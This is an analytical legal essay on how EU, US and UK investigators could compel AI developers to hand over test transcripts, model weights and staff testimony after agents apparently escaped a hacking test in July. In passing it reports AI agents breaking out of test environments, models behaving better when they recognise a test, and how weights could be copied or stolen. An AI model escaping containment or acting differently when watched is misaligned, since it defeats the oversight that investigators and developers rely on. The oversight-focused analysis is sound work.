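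The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) says a Commission spokesman had confirmed them by that date. Mondaq's date of Saturday 29 August is less reliable. Mondaq may have used the date of Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places on that weekend.

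The spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission seems to have asked most of them about copyright and training data. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions went to developers of the most advanced models, though not to all of them, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. She said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release.

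These questions are about practices, so a developer could describe its arrangements for outside evaluators accurately and at length without producing any test records. Starting with them is reasonable because the AI Office would learn from the answers which records exist, but this is only the first stage of the method described above.

It isn't clear whether there was a separate request to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. News agencies reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked both for information, and Euronews reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating them. But the Commission had not previously named any recipients, as cash.ch pointed out, so the October reports may have identified two companies that received the August questions. On 9 November, Virkkunen described to reporters in Lisbon only the August requests and a new set sent to the two companies on 6 November.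 She said that all the companies had answered the August questions and that the AI Office was analysing their replies.

In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports didn't give the Commission an overall picture.

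California found that a count of incidents is of little use without the records. The Commission would learn more by asking for a list of the incidents and the full transcripts and network logs for ten that it chose. Article 91 would probably allow this for any model the Act covers. Uuk reports that three civil society groups have urged the EU to develop the capacity to check companies' claims, including their evaluation results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

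If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 91 doesn't allow it to enter an office. Mondaq notes that Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office might therefore be able to inspect OpenAI's offices when investigating ChatGPT but have to write to the company about the underlying model.

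### Records held by outside evaluators

Article 91 also applies only to the provider of a model, so the Commission can't use it to demand an independent evaluator's notes. Those notes can be valuable because the evaluator may have seen files that the company later deleted or didn't think to mention.

OpenAI agreed to let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the July intrusion. METR has no legal powers, but by late August it had evidently seen more than California had obtained with its subpoenas by November. OpenAI had good reasons to treat METR and California differently. It wanted to understand what had gone wrong, it could agree the scope with METR in advance, and METR wasn't going to sue it.

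The same reasons limit what METR's work can prove. METR called its investigation "brief". It had no power to demand a missing file or question a manager under oath, so it had to rely on the company for assurance that it had seen everything relevant. Access by agreement also varies between companies. In May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it, whereas OpenAI had offered access to a new model unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

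Some companies have promised evaluators more permanent access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would give an outside team desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the team could publish its main findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's editorial control, and could disclose what access it had been refused. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support within hours. Ough is wary of such promises, noting that OpenAI dissolved its "Superalignment" safety unit within a year of announcing it.

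An embedded evaluator would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, except that the company could revoke the evaluator's access. The right to publish what the company refused to provide is the most important part of the pledge, because investigators could use a sentence such as "we asked for the list of excluded attempts and did not receive it" to draft a demand. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is weaker in this respect. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to check that safety controls work, but the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

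### Would compulsion drive evaluators away?

The FTC is expected to examine METR too, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The agency is probably seeking evidence from METR rather than planning to sue it, because METR is a non-profit and the FTC has limited power to sue non-profits.

Demanding records from evaluators could make companies less willing to invite them in. A developer that expects the government to read an evaluator's notes may let the evaluator see transcripts only on the company's own screens, forbid copies, or ask for sensitive findings by phone. It might also have its lawyers hire the evaluator, in the hope of keeping the work privileged. A small evaluator that has to answer a 50-page demand would also have less time to test models.

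An accounting firm made a similar argument in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), when the US tax authority sought its working papers on a client's taxes. The firm said clients would stop being frank with their auditors if officials could read such papers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. It reasoned that companies would still have to cooperate, because an auditor without enough information could refuse to give the accounts a clean opinion, and investors would notice. The tax authority nevertheless adopted a policy of requesting these papers sparingly.

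The comparison with accountants supports the FTC's legal right to METR's notes, but it also suggests why the worry is more serious for AI. American public companies must have their accounts audited, whereas no federal law requires AI developers to have their models evaluated by outsiders. A developer that dislikes the consequences can stop inviting evaluators and lose only some goodwill.

European developers have less freedom to stop using outside evaluators. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation but doesn't specify who must do it. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which allows exceptions. Virkkunen therefore slightly overstated the Act when, according to ECO, she told reporters that it obliges companies with very capable models to use outside experts. A signatory to the Code that stopped using them would still have to explain why to the AI Office.

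The FTC can reduce the harm by asking OpenAI first. OpenAI holds the transcripts, logs and scores that METR saw, so there is little reason to make METR copy them. The agency could then ask METR only for what OpenAI doesn't have or might not volunteer, such as a list of the files METR received, METR's requests for access and the replies. The agency could check that list against what OpenAI produced to find any files that OpenAI left out.

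## Obtaining access to model weights

Transcripts show how a model behaved in the tests its developer chose to run. An investigator who wants to know how it would behave under other instructions, or without its usual safeguards, has to see the model run. The developer can arrange this in several ways, but handing over the weights is the most dangerous.

### Four kinds of access

Querying a model means sending it text or tasks and reading what comes back, as a customer does, while the weights stay on the company's computers. An investigator could rebuild the July test, tell the agents to stay inside it and count how many try to leave. The company can hardly deny the problem if some do, but a test in which none do wouldn't rule it out. After 300 runs without an escape, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about a dozen escapes among 1,200 agents.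 Someone who only sends queries also can't tell whether the company is running the version it tested in July or has left a filter on without saying so.

Examining a model's internals means looking at the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, which researchers can partly interpret. The most useful thing to look for is whether the model behaves well because it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test. The methods are still new, and such a signal may reflect something else, so a careful investigator would treat it as a reason to run more tests.

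Running altered versions of a model means changing its weights with further training, or changing the instructions and tools around them. A model that refuses most hacking tasks will get a low score for hacking, but the score measures its refusals as much as its ability. A modest amount of extra training can remove most refusals and show what a thief or a dishonest employee could get the model to do. OpenAI ran this kind of test in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Tests of altered versions don't show how the unaltered model responds to ordinary customers.

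An investigator who holds a copy of the weights can repeat a test a year later, without the company watching, even if the company has deleted the model or gone out of business. Holding a copy adds little to what the investigator can learn about the model's behaviour, because the company can allow all the other kinds of access on its own machines.

### The size of a copy

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. A model with 1.05 trillion weights would be about as large as Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, it would take up 2.1 terabytes. A connection of one gigabit a second carries 125 million bytes a second, so copying the files would take 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours. Companies often round weights to fewer bits, which makes the files smaller and the model slightly less accurate:

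| Bits per weight | Size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit a second | Chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 terabytes | 4.7 hours | 15 |
| 8 | 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 8 |
| 4 | 0.53 terabytes | 1.2 hours | 4 |

The last column assumes Nvidia's H200, an AI chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so the 16-bit version would in practice need two servers with eight chips each. Such servers cost several hundred thousand dollars each, but a state attorney general could afford to rent sixteen chips for about $50 an hour, at a fairly typical 2025 price of $3 an hour per chip. Rerunning the July test, with 1,200 agents working for three days, would need far more hardware, and the office would also have to find people who know how to run the model safely.

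The same figures apply to a thief, who would need an evening to copy the files and could then rent the chips.

### Whether a British inspector can test or take the weights

Paragraphs (g) to (i) of section 20(2) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* let an inspector take samples of articles and substances, test them and detain them. Weights are not a substance, because section 53 defines a substance as something in solid, liquid, gas or vapour form, and weights are data.

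It is less clear whether model weights are an "article", because the Act doesn't define that word by itself. Section 53 defines only longer phrases, such as "article for use at work", which section 6 uses in setting out manufacturers' duties. Section 20 uses the bare word, so an inspector could argue that Parliament meant something wider. The inspector could cite *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a dispute over an image-generating model. The High Court accepted there that an "article" in copyright law can be electronic and have no physical form, although Getty lost the point on other grounds. The judge read a 1988 statute in the light of later technology, and an inspector would ask a court to do the same for the 1974 Act.

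The company would argue that the section's wording suggests a physical object. An inspector may have an article "dismantled", take possession of it and detain it, and must then leave a notice identifying it, fixed in a conspicuous place if nobody responsible is there to receive it. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to release it until the publisher paid its bill. The Court of Appeal ruled against the firm because nobody can possess an intangible thing such as a database in the way the law then required. The company probably has the better argument about detention, but a court might be more willing to say that an inspector can test something intangible.

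A server is undoubtedly an article, and an inspector who tests a server also tests the model on it, just as an inspector who tests a factory press also tests the software that runs it. But paragraphs (h) and (i) apply only to an article that appears to the inspector to have caused danger to health or safety, or to be likely to cause it. The words "appears to him" leave this to the inspector's judgement, so a court would ask only whether that judgement was reasonable. It would be reasonable for a server whose model controls a robot arm, much harder to justify for a server that stores an unused model, and open to dispute for a server whose agents had broken into another company's database.

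Paragraph (g) lets an inspector take samples even where there is no danger, but a tenth of a model's weights would be useless because the model can't run without the rest. If a company has fifty identical copies of the weights, an inspector might argue that one copy is a sample. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would let the inspector take the whole product without meeting the danger condition in paragraph (i).

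Detaining a server has practical drawbacks too. The example model needs two servers, so an inspector who took one would have only half the model, probably encrypted. The company could carry on using its other copies, whereas a factory can't use a press that an inspector has taken away. Detention might still be worthwhile to preserve a particular drive as evidence.

Section 20(5), one of two safeguards Parliament attached to testing, requires the inspector to consult whoever seems appropriate about the dangers of a proposed test before carrying it out. For a model trained to hack, that would mean at least the company's engineers and the AI Security Institute, and probably the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the government on computer security. The duty covers tests under paragraph (h) but not detention under paragraph (i). An inspector must therefore consult before running the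 model on an isolated machine, but not before taking away a copy, which is much riskier.

Under section 20(4), a person who is present and has responsibilities for the premises can insist on watching the test, unless the inspector thinks this would harm the safety of the state. At the company's own office, that person would be a manager. At a rented data centre, it would be someone from the cloud provider, and the developer might have no right to attend a test of its own model. A developer that does attend may learn the inspector's test tasks and could train the model to pass them next time.

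The inspector might instead call the weights a document under paragraph (k), which would allow copying even without any sign of danger. The Act doesn't define "document", and in *Derby v Weldon (No 9)* (1991) the High Court treated a company's computer database as one, so far as someone could retrieve its information in readable form. But if safety law doesn't require a company to keep a document, the inspector can copy it only if it is "necessary for him to see", and seeing the weights would tell an inspector almost nothing.

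For most purposes, an inspector would do better to leave the weights in place and rely on the general power to examine in paragraph (d) and the duty to assist in paragraph (l). The inspector could choose the tasks and settings, have an engineer run the tasks on an isolated machine, and keep the transcripts.

### Documents and tangible things at the FTC

In an FTC investigation, whether model weights count as documents or tangible things affects how the agency would obtain them. Under section 57b–1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a civil investigative demand can require a company to produce "documentary material" for inspection and copying, and to "submit" tangible things. The next section requires the company to make documents available at its main place of business, unless the two sides agree on another place or a court orders one. FTC staff would therefore start by inspecting the weights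 at OpenAI's offices if they are documents, but OpenAI would have to send them in if they are things.

Under the statute, documentary material includes any "book, record, report, memorandum, paper, communication, tabulation, chart, or other document". Weights are large tables of numbers, so "tabulation" fits them well. OpenAI would reply that everything on the list is something a person reads. The FTC's own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), are broader and include data stored in any electronic medium from which information can be obtained, if necessary after the company translates it into a usable form. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), US courts decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so the FTC couldn't rely on a judge deferring to its rule. But American courts have long treated stored data as documents, and a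 court would probably accept that weights are documentary material. OpenAI would have a stronger objection on relevance, since a consumer-protection investigation can usually be done without the weights.

In 1994, Congress gave the FTC the power to demand tangible things, as the FTC explained when it updated its rules, but the statute doesn't define the term. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, tangible things include electronic media, so a hard drive containing the weights would qualify. However, OpenAI's weights are on drives that probably belong to a cloud provider, so the FTC would in effect be asking OpenAI to buy a drive and copy the weights onto it. OpenAI could object that it only has to submit things that already exist.

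The same rules let the FTC require documents, electronic media and other tangible things for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling". This is the nearest American equivalent of paragraph (h) in the British Act, and it has no danger condition. For documents, though, the statute provides only for inspection, copying and reproduction, so OpenAI could argue that a rule can't add testing. That argument is weaker for tangible things, because making a company submit a faulty heater would serve little purpose if the FTC couldn't test it.

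The FTC also lacks a clear power to make the company run the model while FTC staff watch. Its rules provide for access orders, which let staff examine a company's files on the company's own systems, but these orders are not available in investigations of unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can demand written reports, but a company that answers certifies that it has supplied the information in its "possession, custody, control, or knowledge", which suggests that it need not carry out new experiments. A demand for the weights could still be useful in negotiation, since OpenAI would almost certainly prefer hosting a supervised test to handing them over.

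### Alabama's "all materials"

Alabama's subpoena also leaves the status of weights unclear. Six of the requests ask for "Documents", which the subpoena defines, and six, including Request 7 on the unreleased model, ask for "materials", which it doesn't define.

The state could argue that it meant "materials" to cover more than documents. Even its definition of a document includes any record or other "tangible media of expression", however it is stored. The subpoena's closing order also requires "other tangible evidence", and the Alabama statute behind it refers to physical evidence. If the request does include weights, OpenAI would also have to supply each copy it saved during training, because it must supply every earlier version. Fifty copies of the example model would total 105 terabytes.

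OpenAI could reply that materials relating to a model are files about the model, not its weights, and that the technical instructions would make no sense for weights. The instructions call for images of letter-size pages, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder. At a thousand weights to a page, the example model would fill more than a billion pages. Alabama also accepts CDs, but OpenAI would need about 3,000 of them.

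The rule on proprietary databases favours the state because it requires companies to keep a database's functionality intact. If a court treated the weights as a database, OpenAI would have to send the attorney general's office in Montgomery a working model on an external hard drive. But under the instructions, companies should produce audio, video and similar unusual types of data only after consultation, so OpenAI would have a good reason to consult the office before copying anything.

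A judge would be unlikely to order a company to release such a dangerous file based on an undefined word. Alabama could remove the doubt with one sentence excluding the weights. It might instead ask OpenAI to identify the model's exact version and propose a supervised test. Alabama's statute doesn't expressly entitle the state to such a test, but OpenAI might agree to one in return for a narrower Request 7.

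### Access under Article 92 of the AI Act

The EU has dealt with the question much more directly. *Article 92*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, a body of national representatives. It can do so if information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to show whether the provider is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The article doesn't mention weights, but it lets the Commission request access through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

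The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set out detailed rules. The Commission adopted them on 20 July and published them the next day, and they took effect on 10 August. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* had reported that the draft named source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The adopted text keeps all three and adds internal access and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company gives its own employees, or more.

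Together these cover the four kinds of access fairly well, except that the regulation doesn't say whether "access to model weights" includes taking a copy. A provider would say that access means using something where it is, and that the regulation requires access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The Commission could reply that some evaluations need a copy, for instance if it suspects the provider of tampering with the tests. The provider has the better reading in ordinary cases, because the Commission can usually run the same tests on the provider's machines.

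A provider might also challenge the regulation by arguing that the Commission can't use detailed rules to add weights to a power that mentions only APIs and source code. That challenge would probably fail, because Article 92 gives access to the model, and the model consists largely of its weights. The article mentions source code only as an example of the means of access.

Several of the practical rules address ways a company might frustrate a test. Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and a deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, so that a company can't comply by providing a connection too slow to be useful. The company must also remove technical obstacles that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation, which would include a filter that blocks the test tasks. The Commission can tell the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators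 do, as far as this is needed to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. This protects the test tasks, but if a hacking model escaped during the evaluation, the company's logs might be the best record of how, so the evaluators would need to keep their own.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, either from the scientific panel or after a public call. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and any contracts they have had with any provider, including the company concerned, over at least the previous twelve months. This is sensible, but the people who know most about testing advanced models have usually worked with the companies that make them. METR, for example, examined the July intrusion by agreement with OpenAI, so the Commission would have to consider that connection before appointing it. Christoph had already described the pool of qualified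 independent evaluators as very thin and the AI Office's own unit for these models as small. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The regulation's security requirements are fairly general. Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess whether they have suitable information-security procedures, and the experts must commit to maintaining those procedures and protecting business secrets. The text sets no particular standard for guarding weights, doesn't say where anyone may store them and doesn't require a machine cut off from the internet. Its most specific rule about transfers could hinder an examination, because a document containing malware legally counts as never having reached the Commission. Transcripts of hacking tests contain a lot of working attack code, so the Commission and the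 company would have to agree on a safe format first.

The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 92 yet. By 9 November it had announced only written requests under Article 91 and was still analysing the first replies, so it would struggle to say that the replies were insufficient. It could, however, open an evaluation of systemic risk at once, and the July intrusion would be a good reason to do so.

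### Powers to require a test

Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, can already make a company test its own systems under the Online Safety Act 2023, which it enforces. Section 100 of the Act lets Ofcom require a company to "obtain or generate information", so a company that has never tested something can't simply reply that it has no records. Ofcom can also make the company arrange for an authorised person to watch remotely, in real time, how its systems and algorithms work, or how they perform in a test that Ofcom has demanded. The demand must be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of the information.

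This is close to what an investigator of AI testing needs. The weights stay where they are, the regulator sets the task, and the observer sees the result before the company can edit it. Ofcom's guidance of February 2025 also says its notices can cover documents held outside Britain, where the inspector's powers are weak. Ofcom said in an accompanying statement that the final version gave more detail than the draft on the use of datasets in tests and on the security of companies' systems.

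Ofcom can use section 100 of the Online Safety Act only for its online safety functions, which concern things such as illegal posts and the protection of children. It could ask OpenAI to test whether ChatGPT's search feature leads children to material about self-harm, if that feature makes ChatGPT a search service under the Act, but it couldn't ask whether agents in a hacking test try to escape. If Parliament wanted a power over AI testing, it could copy most of section 100 and change the purpose.

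American courts have worked out another arrangement in copyright lawsuits against AI companies. When a group of authors sued OpenAI in California, the two sides agreed on rules in 2024 for inspecting its training data, which the court approved. The authors' representatives could examine the data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, and could take notes but not copy the data. In a similar case brought by newspapers in New York, OpenAI provided virtual machines on which the newspapers' experts could search the data. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the experts' saved work on one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders, and the experts had to repeat about a week's work. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed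 a change of settings that they had requested. An investigator who tests a model on the company's machines should save the results somewhere else every day.

These inspections concerned training data, which an expert can search on an ordinary computer. A secure room for weights would need a screen connected to isolated servers in a data centre, and clear rules on who may change the settings. California can now ask for one, because its discovery rules let each side in a lawsuit test or sample the other's electronic information. Its earlier subpoenas did not clearly give it that right.

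The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to supply their code, training data and weights on request, and couldn't release a model without taking part. The penalty for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and doesn't appear to have passed either house. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The department is a sensible choice because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and are used to guarding secrets. But the bill lets it require weights without first showing that a test on the company's machines would be inadequate.

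### A government copy or the company's machines

Leaked company emails usually harm only the company and the people named in them, but anyone with the hardware can run leaked model weights. Neither a court order nor punishing the researcher or official who leaked them will recover the copies. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted a link to the weights on a public message board.

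Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another place to attack. For illustration, if a developer had a 1% chance of having its weights stolen in any year, and a state office, with less experience of guarding them, had a 3% chance, one state copy would raise the overall annual risk from 1% to about 4%. If all fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August held copies, the risk would be about 37%. The real figures may be very different, but state offices are plausible targets. In August 2025 criminals attacked the Pennsylvania attorney general's office, disrupting its email, telephones and website. A ransomware gang claimed to have taken 5.7 terabytes of files, more than twice the size of the example model.

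A developer can also use the size of the weight files to protect them. If it limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, copying 2.1 terabytes over the network would take more than 19 days, which would give somebody a fair chance of noticing. Sending the weights on an external hard drive by courier avoids that limit.

Developers' security is also imperfect, as OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents showed. But a developer will keep its copy of the weights whatever the investigator does, so a government copy adds to the existing risk.

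The best argument for taking a copy of the weights is that a company can rig a test it hosts. Volkswagen's diesel cars used software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it ran. A developer could similarly detect an investigator's queries and send them to a safer version of the model. It could also withdraw access when the results became embarrassing.

A digital fingerprint, like the one Alabama requires for each document, can prevent some of this by showing whether anyone has altered the weights. At the start of an investigation, the company could calculate the fingerprint of the July model, give it to the investigator and keep that version unchanged. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the model, so a state office could store it safely. Alabama's instructions specify MD5, but someone can deliberately create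 two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, so a newer method such as SHA-256 would be safer.

For the test, the company would load the frozen version onto isolated servers in its own data centre. An expert working for the investigator would recalculate the fingerprint there, which would take about 35 minutes for the example model at a gigabyte a second. The investigator would then bring the tasks, choose which filters to switch off and take away the transcripts. The expert would also have to check that the servers were using the files with that fingerprint. This check is difficult if the company wrote all the software, which is the main weakness of testing on the company's machines.

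A copy of the weights may still be necessary if a company refuses access, is about to close or seems to be rigging its tests. The investigator should then ask a judge to approve the copy, and have somebody experienced in guarding dangerous secrets hold it. In the United States, an Energy Department laboratory would be a more sensible choice than the consumer division of a state attorney general's office.

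## Obtaining internal safety discussions

A supervised test of the July model could show how it behaves without its filters, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had expected the agents to get out. To learn that, an investigator has to question the people involved or read what they wrote at the time. Reading is rarely enough, because an investigator can't tell from a message such as "fine, go ahead" what the sender had just heard in a meeting. Questioning can also fall short, because people forget, and some have reasons to claim they have forgotten.

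### Questioning staff in Britain

Under section 20(2)(j) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector can question anyone whom they have reasonable cause to believe can give relevant information. That person must answer and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The interviewee may nominate one companion, and nobody else may attend unless the inspector agrees.

At an AI developer, the inspector could question the engineer on duty when an alarm went off, the contractor who built the test environment and the manager who approved the test. The power covers "any person", so it should include people who have left the company, at least if they are in Britain. *Witness statements*, HSE's guide for inspectors, advises seeing witnesses as soon as possible, before they discuss their evidence with others. Inspectors don't have to go through the employer and may contact witnesses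 at home. HSE considers that paragraph (j) also allows an inspector to require written answers if an interview isn't practical. A council inspector could therefore put written questions to a particular engineer without asking HSE to issue a notice under section 27.

Some employees ask to nominate the company's solicitor to accompany them. The HSE tells inspectors to explain that the employer's interests may differ from the employee's. It also cites the solicitors' regulator, which considers it generally inappropriate for an employer's solicitor to attend as the employee's nominee. A solicitor acting for both would have a duty to tell the company what the employee said and a duty to the employee to keep it confidential. The Act doesn't restrict whom employees may nominate, so an employee who insists might still be allowed to bring the company's solicitor.

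Section 20(7) prevents anyone from using a compelled answer as evidence against the person who gave it, or against that person's spouse or civil partner, in any proceedings, but it doesn't protect the employer. Suppose an engineer admits that she muted an alarm and that her manager knew. A prosecutor could use the admission against the company but not against her. According to the HSE, the same applies to a director, who can't refuse to answer to protect the company. The Court of Appeal took that view of similar wording in an environmental law. The House of Lords then dismissed an appeal without dealing with the point, so a company could try to reopen it.

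The protection covers only what the engineer says in the interview. If she had written the same thing in a chat message in June, a prosecutor could use the message against her, because British courts distinguish between evidence that a person has to create and documents that already existed.

Compelled answers are also harder to use in court than voluntary statements. The prosecution usually has to call the witness in person, whereas a voluntary statement can be read out if the defence doesn't object. Inspectors therefore ask for a voluntary statement first and use paragraph (j) only if the witness declines. Some witnesses may prefer to be compelled, because they can then tell their managers they had no choice.

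### Interviews under caution

An inspector who has grounds to suspect a witness of an offence should stop the compelled interview and invite the witness to an interview under caution, which begins with a formal warning that the suspect doesn't have to say anything. Employees commit an offence under section 7 of the Act if they don't take reasonable care for the safety of others affected by their work, and section 37 makes directors and senior managers liable for company offences committed with their consent or connivance or through their neglect.

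The rules then change almost completely, as HSE's *Interviewing suspects* explains. The suspect can refuse to attend, leave at any time and bring a solicitor. But a prosecutor can use the suspect's answers against them, and a court may draw conclusions if the suspect relies at trial on something they didn't mention in the interview. If the suspect is convicted, refusing to attend may count against them at sentencing.

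When a company is itself a suspect, it nominates someone, with written authority from its board, to answer on its behalf. If the inspector also suspects that person individually, and the company can't nominate anyone else, the inspector has to hold two separate interviews. Otherwise a court couldn't tell which answers were the company's and which were the person's, and would probably exclude them all.

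An inspector at an AI developer would usually be more interested in the company's decisions than in one engineer's mistakes. Starting with junior staff would make sense, because they are less likely to be suspects and can say who made the decisions. The most senior people, whose answers matter most, are also the most likely to be questioned under caution and say nothing.

### Sworn testimony in the United States

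The FTC calls its closed sessions of sworn testimony "investigational hearings". The company often chooses and pays the witness's lawyer, so it is likely to learn what she said. If she refuses to answer for fear of incriminating herself, the FTC needs the US Attorney General's approval before it can compel her to answer and protect her against self-incrimination. A witness who answers without first refusing gets no such protection. A British witness who is compelled to answer gets it automatically, which is better for an engineer who doesn't know she has broken a law.

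The FTC can also order a company to name someone to testify on its behalf about specified subjects. That person must report what the company knows or can reasonably find out, as well as what they personally saw. This is useful when examining AI testing, because one engineer may have configured the network, another written the tasks and a third received the alarms. American companies, unlike British ones, have no right against self-incrimination, so they can't refuse to answer on that ground.

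State attorneys general can take sworn testimony where their statutes allow it. Arizona's law is explicit, while Alabama's only implies the power. An HSE inspector can approach an engineer directly, but professional rules generally prevent American lawyers from approaching a company's managers, or the employees whose conduct is in question, without the consent of the company's own lawyer. The rules make an exception for contacts that the law authorises, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers government investigators.

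The rules don't require that consent for former employees, so a state's first useful witness may be someone who has recently resigned. Former employees may worry that talking would breach agreements they signed. In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI released former staff from agreements under which they could have lost vested shares for criticising the company. A subpoena removes much of the worry about breach, because a private contract generally doesn't excuse a witness from testifying.

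### What legal privilege covers

Section 20(8) lets a company withhold from an inspector any document that it could withhold in a High Court lawsuit on grounds of legal privilege. British law recognises two kinds of privilege. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of giving or obtaining legal advice. Litigation privilege covers a wider group of people, including outside experts, but only if they created the document mainly for a lawsuit or prosecution that was under way or reasonably in prospect.

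An inspector very probably cannot use paragraph (j) to make an engineer reveal what the company's lawyer told her, even though section 20(8) mentions only documents. The House of Lords held in *R (Morgan Grenfell) v Special Commissioner* (2002) that Parliament removes legal privilege only by express words or necessary implication, and paragraph (j) contains neither.

American law has two similar protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation, although an opponent with a substantial need for the factual parts can sometimes obtain them.

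In both countries the privilege belongs to the company, so an employee can't waive it. It protects communications but not the facts in them. An engineer who told a lawyer that the test machines could reach the internet doesn't have to repeat the conversation, but she does have to answer if an inspector asks whether they could. Inspectors can therefore learn much of what a company's lawyers keep out of the documents by questioning people.

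Four typical documents would probably fare as follows:

| Document | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's chat message to a colleague | Not privileged | Not privileged |
| Minutes of the committee that approves releases | Only the parts recording legal advice | Only the parts recording legal advice |
| An incident review run by engineers | Not privileged if written to find and fix the fault | Usually not privileged |
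| An incident review commissioned by lawyers | Usually privileged if the company expected a prosecution or lawsuit | Interview notes usually are, but a technical report often isn't |

### The chat message and the minutes

If an engineer writes to a colleague who isn't a lawyer that an agent has contacted an outside server, the message isn't privileged, and adding a lawyer to the chat doesn't change that. It is harder to say whether privilege covers a message she sends directly to the company's lawyer, asking whether the company has to report the contact.

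In the United States that message would probably be privileged under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, learnt that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business. Its general counsel sent questionnaires to managers around the world and interviewed many of them, and the tax authority demanded the results. A lower court had protected only communications with the small group of managers who controlled the company's response. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because more junior employees can get a company into legal trouble and may be the only ones with the information its lawyers need. The Court noted that the government could still question the employees itself.

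The British rule is narrower. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated only the people whom an organisation had authorised to seek and receive legal advice as the lawyer's client. An engineer on the night shift probably isn't one of them, so an inspector might be able to read her message to the company's lawyer, unless litigation was already in prospect. Mondaq's *The Director Of The Serious Fraud Office v Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation* notes that the Court of Appeal doubted this rule in a later case but left it in place. The rule suits small firms, where the person with the facts usually instructs the lawyer, better than it suits a developer with thousands of staff.

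A committee that decides whether to release a model may well include a lawyer. In *Jet2 v Civil Aviation Authority* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a communication qualifies for legal advice privilege only if its dominant purpose is legal advice. The airline Jet2 had sought the regulator's internal drafts of a letter, which lawyers and other staff had reviewed. The court said that a lawyer's presence doesn't make the whole record of a commercial meeting privileged, though the parts in which the lawyer gives legal advice may be. If a release committee spent 55 minutes on test results and launch dates and five on liability, an inspector should get the record of everything except the liability discussion.

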